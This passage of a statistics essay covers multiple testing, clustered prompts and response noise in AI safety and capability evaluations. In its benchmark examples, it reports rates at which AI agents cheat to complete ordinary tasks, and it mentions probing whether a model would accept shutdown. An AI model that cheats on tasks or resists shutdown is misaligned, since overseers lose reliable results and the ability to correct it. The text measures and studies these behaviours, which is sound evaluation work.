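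Westfall–Young's error rate stays closest to 5 percent, but it reaches 6.9 percent with 50 items and 0/1 scores. That figure pools at least 2,000 simulated data sets, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Either the simulated models were not fully interchangeable, or the software's version of the test is not exact.

### Why corrections are so conservative with few 0/1 scores

The individual tests are conservative even before correction for multiple testing. At the 5 percent level, the mid-p McNemar test falsely rejected the null hypothesis 0.9 percent of the time with 20 items and 3.2 percent with 100. The exact version's rates were 0.3 and 1.8 percent. The rates are low because short evaluations contain few items on which two models disagree.

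A correction makes this worse because it requires smaller p-values than so few disagreements can produce. If two models disagree on D items and the same model does better on all of them, the mid-p value is 1/2^D. For the three pairs among 3 models, Holm's first threshold is 0.05/3, so the first rejection requires at least 6 disagreements. For the 190 pairs among 20 models, it requires at least 12.

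Suppose three equally good models answer 15 items, and any two disagree on each item with probability 0.2. A pair has 3 disagreements on average and reaches 6 or more in 6 percent of cases. With exactly 6, all 6 favor the same model one time in 32. Adding up the possibilities for all three pairs gives an FWER of at most 0.5 percent, a tenth of the rate the developer was willing to accept. Westfall–Young is less conservative because it compares the largest difference with what shuffles of the same sparse table can produce.

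Despite these differences in FWER, the procedures had similar power. The study counts how often a procedure finds the best model significantly different from every other model. Averaged over all sizes, the results were:

| Procedure | 0/1 scores | Continuous scores |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 21.0% | 39.3% |
| Holm | 21.9% | 40.5% |
| Shaffer | 22.8% | 41.6% |
| Romano–Wolf | 22.8% | 41.5% |
| Westfall–Young | 22.9% | 41.6% |

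Shaffer's procedure matches the resampling methods without resampling. It improves on Holm by using the logical relations among the hypotheses. With four models there are six pairs, but if one pair differs, at most three of the other five null hypotheses can be true. Shaffer therefore compares the second-smallest p-value with α/3, whereas Holm compares it with α/5. On small samples from real benchmark results, with three or five models and 0/1 scores, Shaffer had slightly more power than Westfall–Young (15.1 percent versus 14.4 percent).

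The study recommends Romano–Wolf for 30 items or more, unless any model has fewer than five cases of its rarer outcome. In that case Romano–Wolf can exceed its promised error rate, and the study recommends Shaffer instead. Many safety evaluations would fall under this exception, since a model that fails on 1 percent of 300 safety prompts has only three failures. The study advises against Westfall–Young partly because it is slow, but its runs averaged about half a second at most, which hardly matters to someone analyzing a single evaluation.

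These FWER figures show only weak control, since all the models were equal. The study's confidence intervals give some idea of what can happen when models differ. With 0/1 scores, the intervals from a bootstrap version of max-T all contained the true differences 95.4 percent of the time when the models were equal, but only 86.4 percent of the time when some were better than others. The shortfall is not itself an FWER, because it also includes intervals that miss a nonzero difference.

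The bootstrap did even worse in a test on real data. A small model had sorted 120 customer support tickets under each of eight prompts, and the study repeatedly drew 20 of the tickets at random. For each draw, it computed bootstrap intervals for the differences between all 28 pairs of prompts and widened them with Šidák's correction. In about 90 percent of the draws, at least one interval missed the difference in the full set of tickets. One reason is that the bootstrap interval has zero width when two prompts score the same on every one of the 20 tickets. With an interval designed for paired 0/1 scores, at least one miss occurred in only 0.6 percent of the draws.

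### Why max-T gains little when the hypotheses are pairs of models

Max-T gains less on shared items than the strong correlation between the models' scores would suggest, because the part that all the models share cancels when one score is subtracted from another. If the scores have equal variances and equal correlations, A − B and A − C have a correlation of one half, however similar the models are. Differences without a model in common, such as A − B and C − D, are then uncorrelated.

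This fits the uncorrected FWER of 19.2 percent (standard error 0.9) that Mandujano Reyes found for four equal models. The large-sample rate, calculated from the distribution of the range of four normal variables, is 20.3 percent. The simulated rate is lower than the 26.5 percent for independent tests because some pairs have a model in common. Mandujano Reyes links the difference to the correlation of 0.5 between the models' scores, but the rate would be about the same if the scores were uncorrelated.

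With four models, Bonferroni requires a test statistic of 2.64 for significance, and a method given the correlations would require 2.57. With ten models, the thresholds are 3.26 and 3.16. Real results show a similar gap. *Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) compares 15 language models in pairs under two prompt settings, for 210 comparisons on one benchmark. Bonferroni's threshold is 3.68, and the threshold based on the estimated correlations is 3.51. The lower threshold improves precision about as much as 9 percent more items would. A developer who compares two models on five strongly correlated hazards can gain more, because those correlations do not cancel.

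Mandujano Reyes also tried a repeated-measures analysis of variance, a single test of whether any of the models differ. It rejected in 5.2 percent of the runs, compared with 4.2 percent for Bonferroni.

### What correction changes in published comparisons

Published comparisons show how often a correction changes the conclusions, but they cannot establish an error rate. Mandujano Reyes compared six models with similar accuracies on MMLU-Pro, between 23.8 and 29.1 percent. Five pairs differed significantly before correction, and three of them were still significant after it. One of those three differences, between Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Yi-6B, also depended on the choice of test. A mixed-effects model, which estimates the variation between questions and between subjects, gave it a p-value of 0.0034, just above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0033.

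*evalci* found that three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in its ranking were not significant after Holm's correction for all 36 pairs. One was Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.8-point lead over GPT-4o on 14,042 questions, with an adjusted p-value of 0.065. Only the models' total accuracies were public, so the paper reconstructed lists of right and wrong answers from them and used unpaired tests. Paired tests on the real answers would probably find more gaps significant. The other five gaps all have an adjusted p-value of 0.0036, which is what Holm's correction gives for 36 comparisons if the smallest unadjusted p-value is 1/10,000, the minimum possible with 9,999 shuffles.

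The paper checks its software against established libraries and, for small samples, against a full list of sign patterns. These checks can catch programming errors but do not test whether evaluation data meet the methods' assumptions.

Correcting for multiple comparisons can make changes harder to detect when failures are rare, as a safety study illustrates. In *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, Maddula (2026) gave five models the same 300 harmful requests and six altered versions of each. The study used exact McNemar tests, paired by request, to compare each model's rate of harmful compliance on each altered version with its rate on the originals. With 30 comparisons, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0017. Sixteen changes were significant, all in three of the models. The other two models rarely complied with the original requests, and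 none of their 12 changes was significant.

For one of those two, Llama 3.2 3B, no drop in compliance could have been significant under Bonferroni. The model complied with 10 of the 300 original requests and, in three of the altered versions, with none. That is the largest drop possible, and its exact p-value is 2/2^10, or 0.00195, which the Bonferroni correction raises to 0.059. Holm would have rejected these three null hypotheses, because after 16 rejections its threshold rises to 0.05/14, or 0.0036. But even a significant drop would not have shown that the altered requests made the model safer, because it misunderstood between 42 and 92 percent of them in those three versions.

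### Searching for patterns in one model's errors

Evaluators also run many tests when they look for the kinds of items on which a single model fails. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) proposes a procedure for this called JANUS. It takes a list of yes/no properties, such as whether a question requires a long chain of lookups, and compares the model's error rates on items with and without each property. It then shuffles the yes/no labels across items to create decoy properties that have no real connection with the errors.

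JANUS estimates the share of false findings from the decoys. If there are L real properties and K decoys, and R real properties and D decoys show a difference above some threshold, the estimate is

(L/K) × D / R.

The procedure selects the lowest threshold at which this estimate is at most 10 percent. A selected property counts as confirmed only if it also shows a difference of at least 10 percentage points, in the same direction, on items the evaluators had set aside.

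The paper compares JANUS with a max-T test at the 5 percent level. The max-T test shuffles the model's errors across the items, using the same shuffle for every property. On 160 artificial lookup questions, JANUS confirmed six properties and max-T confirmed three. Five of the six describe overlapping groups of questions with long lookup chains, so they probably reflect one weakness. On two public benchmarks, neither method confirmed any property.

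To count false reports, the researchers shuffled all the errors 50,000 times, so that every finding was false. For one benchmark, LongBench v2, JANUS selected at least one property in 23.0 percent of these data sets and confirmed at least one in 8.5 percent. Most of these false reports come from the formula, which estimates the share of false findings as zero when no decoy exceeds the threshold (D = 0). With 41 real properties and 100 decoys that all behave alike, a real property has the largest difference with probability 41/141, or 29 percent. This is the same mistake as leaving out the added 1 in a permutation p-value. With D + 1 in the formula, a single property that exceeded every decoy would have an estimated share of 0.41 and would not pass. Using 1,000 decoys instead of 100 also reduced false selections, to 9.8 percent.

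Repantis and colleagues state that JANUS does not guarantee a limit on the average share of false findings. Because the researchers shuffled all the errors, their test does not show how often JANUS produces a false pattern alongside a real one. JANUS also had little power on these small samples. When the researchers simulated a real difference of 15 percentage points, it confirmed the pattern less than 10 percent of the time.

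### Correct tests of biased grades

The results so far assume that the scores are correct, but an AI grader can favor one group of answers. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* shows this in a study of 860 essays by English learners. Trained human raters gave essays on four topics nearly equal average scores (p = 0.47 for any difference). The study also averaged the scores of six AI graders, whose agreement with the human raters was good by the usual standards (weighted kappa of 0.66). With the averaged AI scores, three of the six pairwise differences between topics were significant after Holm's correction. The AI graders had rated one topic 0.15 points too high and another 0.06 points too low on a five-point scale.

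Holm's correction limits false rejections of hypotheses about the AI graders' scores, and those scores did differ between topics, so the correction did not fail here. Better agreement with humans does not always reduce false positives. In the study's simulations with five-point grades, the false positive rate was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90. A grader with a slight bias but little random error gives consistent scores, which makes the bias easy for a test to detect.

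The study's remedy is prediction-powered inference, which estimates the grader's errors from a random sample of human labels and includes the uncertainty of that estimate in the test. With 30 human labels per topic, the p-value for the essays rose to 0.31. A false finding survived in 3.7 percent of 300 repeat analyses, each with a different random choice of essays for human labeling.

### Shuffling the results of real models

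Simulated scores may not resemble real ones, so Li and Ni also measured their method's FWER on real results. They gave 15 open models 2,365 questions from ARC-Easy, a science test, and gave 11 of these models the same number of questions from each of three other benchmarks. Each model answered every question under 16 combinations of wording and answer order, once without solved examples in the prompt and once with two.

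Their method calculates an interval for every pair of models in each of the two settings, and all the intervals should be correct simultaneously in 95 percent of cases. It takes the common threshold from a normal distribution with the estimated correlations. Gaussian prepivoting uses the same kind of calculation but repeats it inside every shuffle. The evalstats simulations compare eleven strategies that do not include prepivoting, so they cannot show whether it would improve the error rates on AI evaluation data.

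To create a true null hypothesis, Li and Ni randomly reassigned the models' complete sets of scores on each question to the model names. They did this 200 times per benchmark and counted how often the method found at least one difference:

| Benchmark | FWER after shuffling |
|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 6.5% |
| HellaSwag | 6.0% |
| MMLU | 7.0% |
| OpenBookQA | 5.0% |

Each figure has a standard error of 1.5 to 1.8 percentage points, so all four are compatible with 5 percent. Together they give 49 false alarms in 800 shuffles, or 6.1 percent, so the true rate could be slightly above 5 percent. In a separate simulation with 2,000 data sets, the rate was 4.3 percent.

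The check is informative because the method relies on a normal approximation, which could have failed on real scores. It would tell us much less about a permutation test, because the shuffle makes the model names exchangeable, and a test that uses the same shuffles is then exact by construction. A pass would show that the software works, but not that the names were exchangeable in the original data.

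If a benchmark contains ten versions of one question, a model that is better at one version will probably be better at the others too. Evaluators should worry about this correlation, but Li and Ni's shuffle can remove it by reassigning the scores separately for each version. The measured FWER could then be close to 5 percent even if the error rate on the original data were much higher.

### Comparing a model with itself

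Running the same model twice creates a true null hypothesis without any shuffling. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses this to check a method for detecting whether further training has changed a model's behavior. In this method, an AI grader classifies the model's answers to questions such as whether it would accept being shut down. Before comparing a model with its retrained version, Kaplan compares two independent samples of answers from the unchanged model. Kaplan reports no difference between the samples and finds that most of the noise came from variation in the model's answers rather than from the grader.

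A same-model test covers the whole process of collecting data, so it can detect that a provider changed the model between runs or that the grader became stricter. But a few passes are weak evidence about the error rate. A procedure with a 20 percent false positive rate still passes a single test four times out of five. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 5 percent, an evaluator would need 59 independent passes with no failures.

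Li and Ni ran thousands of such comparisons, but with different prompts in each run. They randomly split each model's 16 combinations of wording and answer order into two halves and compared the model's scores on the two. The thresholds were strict enough to allow for comparing all the pairs on a benchmark, so sampling error alone should have produced a false winner in roughly 0.1 percent of these single comparisons. When they averaged the settings with and without solved examples, they found a winner in 18.7 percent of 9,600 splits. Requiring the same winner in both settings reduced this to 3.6 percent.

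The false winners appear because changing the prompt's wording can affect a model's answers to many questions at once, and adding questions does not average this out. Li and Ni describe the comparison as a stress test outside their guarantee, which requires every model to answer under the same prompts. A developer who tests two models with different prompt templates can therefore find a statistically significant difference even if the models are identical.

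An evaluator who treated every paraphrase of a question as a separate item could pass a same-model test and still report far too many differences between models. When both runs use identical prompts, the model has the same chance of failing each prompt in both runs, so a group of related prompts cannot favor one run over the other. Such a group can favor one of two different models, so Kaplan resamples whole questions together with their six paraphrases.

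## When do items stop being exchangeable?

A sign-flip test that flips the sign of each prompt's score difference separately treats the prompts as independent draws. Many safety prompts are not independent, because developers write one request and then produce translations, paraphrases and disguised versions of it. Prompts with a common origin form a cluster. If a new model handles one prompt in a cluster worse than the old model, it will often handle the others worse too. The clusters are then the independent units, so a valid test has to swap the two models' scores on a whole cluster at once.

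### How suites come to contain clusters

In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) test a language model for legal, tax and journalistic work on a safety suite of 11,167 cases. The suite contains 3,867 base prompts, each of which starts a family, and 7,300 fixed variants within those families. Treating all the cases as independent would overstate the evidence, but keeping only the base prompts would discard almost two thirds of the cases.

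SORRY-Bench, which tests whether models refuse unsafe requests, has a more regular structure. *Refusing Intent, Not Form* (2026) describes 440 base prompts and five altered versions of each, which use a simple cipher, logical appeals, misrepresentation, slang or technical terms, so the prompts form 440 clusters of six.

Templates can produce far larger clusters. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) turn 200 requests from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, into 216,486 prompts in 60 languages. A language model replaces the harmful words in a request with labeled blanks, translates the template and writes two paraphrases of it. It then fills each of the three templates with five sets of terms, giving up to 15 harmful prompts per request and language. Harmless and culturally adapted versions add to the total, so each request has more than a thousand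 descendants on average. For training, they build a separate collection in the same way, and they keep all the descendants of a request on the same side of the split between training and test data. A significance test should likewise keep each request's descendants together.

Clusters also arise without rewriting. Reading tests include several questions about one passage, coding tests include many tasks from one software repository, and agent evaluations include several attacks in one scenario.

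### Why separate sign flips fail

Suppose two prompts ask for the same phishing email in slightly different words, and each model treats them alike. The differences between the models on the two prompts can be (1, 1) or (−1, −1), but never (1, −1). Swapping the model labels on only one prompt would change (1, 1) into an impossible result, so that swap is not valid. The two prompts are still exchangeable with each other, but their differences are not independent.

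We can find the size of the error by comparing variances. Suppose a suite has G independent clusters of m items each, or N = Gm items. Under the null hypothesis of equal average failure rates, the difference on an item has mean zero and variance σ². Let r be the correlation between two differences from the same cluster.

1. The sum of the m differences in a cluster has the variance mσ² + m(m − 1)rσ², because each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of items adds a covariance of rσ².
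2. The clusters are independent, so the average over all N items has the variance (σ²/N) × [1 + (m − 1)r].
3. Separate flips give the two items in a pair independent signs, whose product averages zero. The covariances therefore disappear, and the flipped average has a variance of only about σ²/N.

The real variance is therefore larger than the flipped one by the factor

1 + (m − 1)r.

With m = 10 and r = 0.3, the factor is 3.7, so the standard deviation of the real average is 1.92 times that of the flipped average. The test rejects at 1.96 flipped standard deviations, which equals 1.02 real standard deviations. Chance alone produces a difference that large about 31 percent of the time, although the nominal level is 5 percent. More clusters of the same kind would not lower this rate, because the factor would stay the same.

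Bonferroni and Holm cannot fix this problem. Both assume that each p-value is valid, and dependence between items makes the p-values too small. At the Bonferroni threshold of 0.01 for five hazards, each test in the example would falsely reject about 18 percent of the time. If the hazards were independent, the FWER after correction would be about 63 percent.

When clusters differ in size, m in the formula becomes the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by N, which gives large clusters more weight. The families in Chen and colleagues' suite have 2.9 members on average. If they were all about that size and r were 0.3, the factor would be 1.6 and the test would falsely reject about 12 percent of the time. If 730 of the families had ten variants each and the others had none, the total number of items would be the same, but the factor would be 3.2 and the false rejection rate would be 27 percent.

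### Correlated differences, not correlated scores

The correlation r describes the *differences* between two models' scores, and it can be much lower than the correlation between one model's scores. Suppose half the variance in a model's grades on a reading test comes from passages being easy or hard for both models, 5 percent from how well a passage suits that model, and 45 percent from independent noise. One model's grades on questions about the same passage then have a correlation of 0.55. Subtracting one model's grades from the other's removes the shared difficulty, which leaves r = 0.05/(0.05 + 0.45) = 0.10. With ten questions per passage, the factor is 1.9, whereas using 0.55 instead would give almost 6.

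Taking the difference between two models' scores can also increase the correlation within a passage. If 80 percent of the variance in scores comes from the difficulty of individual questions, which both models share, 10 percent from the model's fit with the passage and 10 percent from noise, the scores within a passage have a correlation of only 0.1. The differences have a correlation of 0.5, because subtraction removes the variance from question difficulty.

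The language of a prompt can still affect the comparison between models after the subtraction. On the 200 original English requests, Neuwinger and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B gave harmful answers to 13.0 percent and Olmo-3.1-32B to none. On the translated prompts, the average rates were 5.3 percent for Llama and 13.7 percent for Olmo. Llama was less safe than Olmo in English but safer on average in translation, so prompts in the same language can favor the same model.

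If two models have the same chance of failing on every prompt and their answers are independent, r is zero and separate flips remain valid. Clusters are a problem when the models are equally safe on average but the difference between them varies by cluster.

### Flipping whole clusters

The remedy is to give every item in a cluster the same sign. The product of any two signs within a cluster is then always 1, so flipping preserves the covariances. The developer sums the differences in each cluster and flips the signs of the totals. With several hazards, the developer swaps all of the two models' scores on a cluster together, and the max-T procedure continues as before.

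The fraud comparison with 15 prompts against the new model and 5 against the old one shows how much this can matter. Suppose its 300 prompts come from 30 templates with ten versions each. The p-value depends on how the 20 disagreements fall across the templates:

| Where the disagreements fall | Totals against the new model | Totals against the old model | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 unrelated prompts | fifteen of 1 | five of 1 | 0.041 |
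| Nine templates | 3, 3, 3, 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 1 | 0.21 |
| Four templates | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 0.63 |

The failure rates are identical in all three rows. But in the last row, the new model did worse on three templates and better on one, which is hardly evidence of a difference between the models.

A test that flips whole clusters is exact if the clusters are independent and the two models' sets of scores on each cluster are exchangeable. Equal failure rates are no longer enough, even with 0/1 scores, because a cluster total can take many values. If only the failure rates are equal, the test can reject too often when there are few clusters, as it does for graded scores on a few prompts. The error shrinks as the number of clusters grows, but adding items to each cluster does not remove it.

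Some interpretability research flips the signs of whole clusters, as FDE-Bench does. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) tests which layers of Mistral-7B pass on information about a survey respondent's identity. The experiment replaces the model's internal activations for one demographic group with those for another. For each type of identity, it uses 12 pairs of groups and 20 questions per pair. Questions within a pair share two personas, so Robbani flips their signs together. The test goes through all 4,096 sign patterns and compares each layer's result with the maximum over the 32 layers under each pattern.

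Medical researchers have the same problem when they assign a treatment to whole clinics or villages. Watson, Akinyemi and Hemming (2023), in *Permutation‐based multiple testing corrections for P‐values and confidence intervals*, reassign the treatment among whole clusters and combine this with the Bonferroni, Holm and Romano–Wolf corrections. In their simulations, Romano–Wolf kept its nominal error rate when the outcomes were correlated and was more efficient than the other two. Random assignment justifies the permutations in such a trial, but an evaluator who compares two existing models has assigned nothing at random and must assume that their scores on a cluster are exchangeable.

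An evaluator who wants a confidence interval can redraw whole clusters with replacement or use a clustered standard error. The clustered standard error adds to the usual variance formula the products of deviations within each cluster, which separate flips remove. Both methods need many clusters. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated clustered evaluations with 3 to 100 questions and found that intervals based on clustered standard errors missed the true accuracy too often in small samples. Only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage at every size, but it had an advantage because the data were simulated from that same model.

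### What whole-cluster tests cost

If G clusters each have a nonzero total difference, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/2^G, which occurs when the same model does better on all of them. The same formula applies to single prompts, but a suite has far fewer clusters than prompts, so the minimum is larger for clusters.

| Clusters with a difference | Smallest p-value | Most tests Bonferroni can cover at 5 percent |
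|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0625 | none |
| 6 | 0.031 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.0078 | 6 |
| 10 | 0.0020 | 25 |
| 11 | 0.0010 | 51 |
| 14 | 0.00012 | 409 |

With G clusters, the smallest possible p-value is 2/2^G, so five clusters can never give a significant result at the 5 percent level, even if each contains a thousand prompts. Bonferroni multiplies this minimum by the number of tests, so 30 tests need at least 11 clusters. Max-T does not multiply it. With eight clusters and 30 hazards, max-T could in principle reach an adjusted p-value of 0.0078, whereas Bonferroni could not go below 0.23. Max-T only gets close to 0.0078 if the hazards are strongly correlated. Otherwise, some other hazard will match the observed maximum in many of the 256 patterns.

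The loss of precision comes from the design of the suite. With G clusters of m items, the variance of the average difference is

(σ²/G) × [r + (1 − r)/m].

If r is 0.3, ten versions per template give a variance of 0.37σ²/G, and infinitely many would give 0.30σ²/G, only 19 percent less. Doubling the number of templates halves the variance, so a developer with a fixed budget should usually write new scenarios rather than reword old ones.

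The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, shows why the choice of unit matters. One of its benchmarks measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, it reports the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that each variant ran five times. Repeated runs make each scenario's cheating rate more precise but do not add scenarios. If scenarios in the same environment share tools and loopholes, there may be as few as 11 independent units.

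GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. With these averages, the 7.2-point gap could come from two scenarios in which Neon cheats nine times out of ten, or from ten in which it cheats about one time in five. The p-value from flipping scenarios is at least 0.5 if only two scenarios differ, but 0.002 if ten differ, all in the same direction.

Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 percent of runs. No scenario can contribute more than 100 points, so its gap to Astra must involve at least 16 of the 25 scenarios. If scenarios are independent, a standard bound on sums with random signs puts the p-value for this pair below 0.02. But comparing all 20 models gives 190 pairs and a Bonferroni threshold of 0.00026. Flipping 25 scenarios can produce a p-value that small. The smallest p-value possible from flipping 11 environments is 0.00098, so no pair could be significant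 with that test, however large its gap. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to prevent models from training on them, so outsiders depend on the company to say which scenarios are related.

### How strongly do real items move together?

Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to measure dependence between prompts using permutations, in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*. They listed which models answered each prompt correctly and measured how similar these lists were for every pair of prompts. They then shuffled each model's results across the prompts, which leaves its accuracy unchanged. On three benchmarks with right and wrong answers, the similarities from the real results had a clearly different distribution from those from the shuffled results.

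This test cannot separate clusters from ordinary differences in difficulty. If some prompts are hard for every model, their lists of results will look alike even if the prompts have nothing else in common, and shared difficulty cancels when a developer compares two models. One of the test statistics, the average share of models with the same result on two prompts, could not detect anything because it depends only on each model's accuracy, which shuffling never changes. This explains why its p-values were between 0.52 and 0.60. More relevantly, other ways of weighting the prompts, some based on clusters, shifted performance by up to 10 percent and moved models by up to five places in a ranking of 14.

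Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, convert each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and group neighboring prompts. In their Bayesian model, the number of groups is unknown and all prompts in a group have the same chance of success. On four sets of attacks from the security-testing tool Garak, treating prompts as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. This factor comes from counting each group as one prompt, which would be right for a comparison of two models only if the differences between their scores were perfectly correlated within each group. At lower correlations, the overstatement is smaller.

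Clusters can also change which model looks better. On attacks that use terminal control codes, the success rate averaged over prompts was 31 percent for Mamba-2.8B and 21 percent for Pythia-2.8B. When Llewellyn and colleagues used clusters labeled by people and counted each one equally, the rates were 20 and 23 percent. A permutation test can use either average, but the null hypotheses differ. Averaging over prompts tests for a difference on the particular mix of prompts in the suite, while averaging over clusters tests for a difference across kinds of attack. The developer should choose between them before seeing the results.

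Dependence between comparisons had a modest effect in Lit2Test, a benchmark in which four models propose research ideas based on 200 groups of papers. For each group, an AI judge compares all six pairs of proposals, so each proposal appears in three comparisons. In *What Proves You Wrong*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) resampled the 1,200 pairs and then the 200 groups. Resampling groups widened the confidence intervals by 11 to 27 percent, but the models' ranking was the same in all 10,000 resamples. If standard errors were too small by that much, a test at the 5 percent level would falsely reject about 8 to 12 percent of the time.

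A result from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks from 12 repositories, seems to point the other way. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) put models in the same tier when the data cannot determine their order. The leading tier contained 13 models when they resampled tasks from the whole pool, 12 when they resampled within each repository and only 4 when they let all the tasks in a repository vary together.

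The smaller tier does not show that clustering makes the ranking more certain, because the two methods had different noise levels. Resampling from the whole pool drew only 268 tasks at a time, which made the scores about 37 percent noisier than those from 500 tasks, while the cluster method worked at the noise level of the full suite. The cluster method also multiplied each repository's deviations by one of six random values, whereas a sign flip uses only +1 and −1. Six values produce more combinations from 12 repositories, but symmetry justifies only the sign changes, so the method, which Xu and colleagues call a stress test, has no exactness guarantee.

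The same stress test gave clearer evidence on 114 customer-service tasks about telecommunications. When tasks in the same subcategory varied together, the leader's share of first places fell from 94.3 to 75.5 percent, even though the cluster method started from the lower noise level. With only three subcategories, the new figure is very uncertain, and a whole-cluster sign-flip test could not produce a p-value below 0.25.

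### Unknown and overlapping clusters

Developers often do not know which prompts belong together, and when they are unsure whether two groups are related, merging them is safer. Flipping a merged group is still valid when its parts are independent, as long as the models' scores on the merged group are exchangeable, and merging only reduces power. Splitting a real cluster removes the covariances between its parts and produces false positives. The grouping should come from the prompts' text or from records of how the developers created them, because a grouping chosen after looking at the p-values would favor the desired result.

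Similar wording is only a rough guide, because differently worded requests may exploit the same weakness and nearly identical ones may fall on opposite sides of a model's refusal boundary. Human labels are not always better. On the attacks with terminal control codes, Llewellyn and colleagues found that their model predicted held-out results slightly worse with human labels than with the best automatic grouping. They suggest that rigid groups may work poorly when it is unclear which prompts are independent.

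A developer can instead calculate how much correlation it would take to overturn a result. If the difference is z standard errors from zero under the assumption of independence, it loses significance at the 5 percent level when the variance is more than (z/1.96)² times too small. Setting this equal to the inflation factor gives

r = [(z/1.96)² − 1] / (m − 1).

For z = 3 and clusters of ten, r is 0.15, so the result is doubtful if the developer cannot rule out a correlation that high. For z = 6, r would have to be 0.93.

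Overlapping clusters are harder, because one item can belong to two clusters that are not nested. In the collection by Neuwinger and colleagues, every prompt has both an original request and a language. Suppose the difference between two models on a prompt is the sum of a request effect, a language effect and independent noise. With 200 requests and 60 languages, the variance of the average is roughly

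σ²(request)/200 + σ²(language)/60.

Flipping by request captures the request term but misses nearly all of the language term, and flipping by language does the reverse. If the two effects have equal variances and the noise is negligible, a nominal 5 percent test falsely rejects about 34 percent of the time when it flips by request and 8 percent when it flips by language. Running both tests and keeping the larger p-value is safer, but the false rejection rate in large samples can still reach about 17 percent, because the larger of the two variances can be as little as half of their sum.

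A better approximation adds the two flipped variances and compares the average difference with a normal distribution. The sum counts the noise twice, which makes the test slightly conservative, and the approximation needs many requests and many languages. If the developer only wants to draw a conclusion about these 60 languages as a fixed list, flipping by request is enough, because under the null hypothesis the language effects average exactly zero over the list.

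*BLINDSPOT* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that use software tools, has clusters that overlap less regularly. It runs each of 22 attack families in every scenario where that attack is possible, so each run belongs to both a scenario and an attack family. The two most common families have 176 runs each, and more specialized ones have fewer. Merging all overlapping clusters would be cautious, but an attack family that appears in most scenarios would join them into one huge cluster. If only one cluster remains, the smallest possible p-value is 1. Adding the variances for scenarios and attack families avoids this problem, but the normal approximation may be poor with only 22 families of very unequal size.

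## When do model responses stop being exchangeable?

When a model answers one prompt ten times, it produces ten scores for one item. The scores share the prompt's difficulty, so they form a cluster, as do scores from ten versions of one template. Permuting each cluster as a unit does not make the scores exchangeable if the two models being compared answered under different conditions, or if the grader treats the models differently. Swapping the model labels can then change the distribution of the scores even if both models are equally safe.

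### Item variation and response noise

Let D² be the variance across prompts of the expected difference between two models' scores, and let τ² be the average variance that response noise adds to the difference between two single answers. If each model answers n prompts k times, independently, the average difference has the variance

(D² + τ²/k) / n.

More answers per prompt shrink only the second term, whereas more prompts shrink both. With a fixed budget of M = nk answers, the variance is (kD² + τ²)/M, so new prompts are always better than repeats. Repeats make sense when prompts are harder to get than answers, such as when experts write each prompt by hand.

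Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimated how much item variation and response noise each contribute to the standard error for many pairs of models. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems with about 1,000 answers from each model to each problem, item variation typically contributed less than half as much as response noise. For two training runs from the same starting point, tested on SWE-bench Verified, it contributed about a sixth as much. The ratio also depends on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, response noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and item variation dominated at 0.2, while the total hardly changed. All these benchmarks score correctness, so the ratios may differ for harmful responses.

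If item variation contributes half as much standard error as response noise, collecting ten answers per prompt instead of one cuts the total standard error by 47 percent, and no number of answers could cut it by more than 55 percent. To find the ratio for their own suite, developers have to subtract the leftover response noise, τ²/k, from the variance of the prompt averages. With five answers per MATH500 problem, Wang found that skipping this step left the estimate of D² off by about 70 percent, even with 2,000 resampled problems.

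Safety scores are noisy too. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) tested four models on 90 prompts from 18 risk categories, repeating each prompt up to 100 times. At temperature 0, which should make repeated answers nearly identical, Gemma 3N E4B failed in 19.5 percent of its 9,000 answers and GPT-OSS-20B in 7.8 percent. But with three answers per prompt, the two models had almost the same safety score, 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1.

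Broadwater attributes the contrast to the number of answers, but this can't be the whole explanation, because more answers make an average more precise without changing its expected value. The safety score gives 0 to a harmful or incoherent answer and 0.5 to one that fails to refuse clearly. On that scale, the 9,000 answers average 0.88 for Gemma and 0.92 for GPT-OSS. Gemma's 0.978 is more than three standard errors above 0.88, even assuming that its three answers to each prompt always agreed. The two rounds of testing probably differed in some other way, perhaps in the grading or how the services ran the models.

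Repeated answers reveal prompts on which a model fails only occasionally. A model that fails on a prompt 5 percent of the time has an 86 percent chance of passing three trials in a row, but only a 0.6 percent chance of passing 100 in a row.

### Which answers should move together?

Suppose a developer collects k answers per prompt from each model, pairs them up arbitrarily, and flips the sign of every difference separately. This treats each pair of answers as a new prompt. As with separate flips inside a cluster of prompts, the real variance is larger than the flipped one by the factor

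1 + (k − 1)r, where r = D²/(D² + τ²).

If item variation contributes half as much standard error as response noise, r is 0.2. A test at the 5 percent level then falsely rejects 24 percent of the time with ten answers per prompt and 67 percent of the time with 100. If item variation contributes only a sixth as much, these rates fall to 8 and 31 percent.

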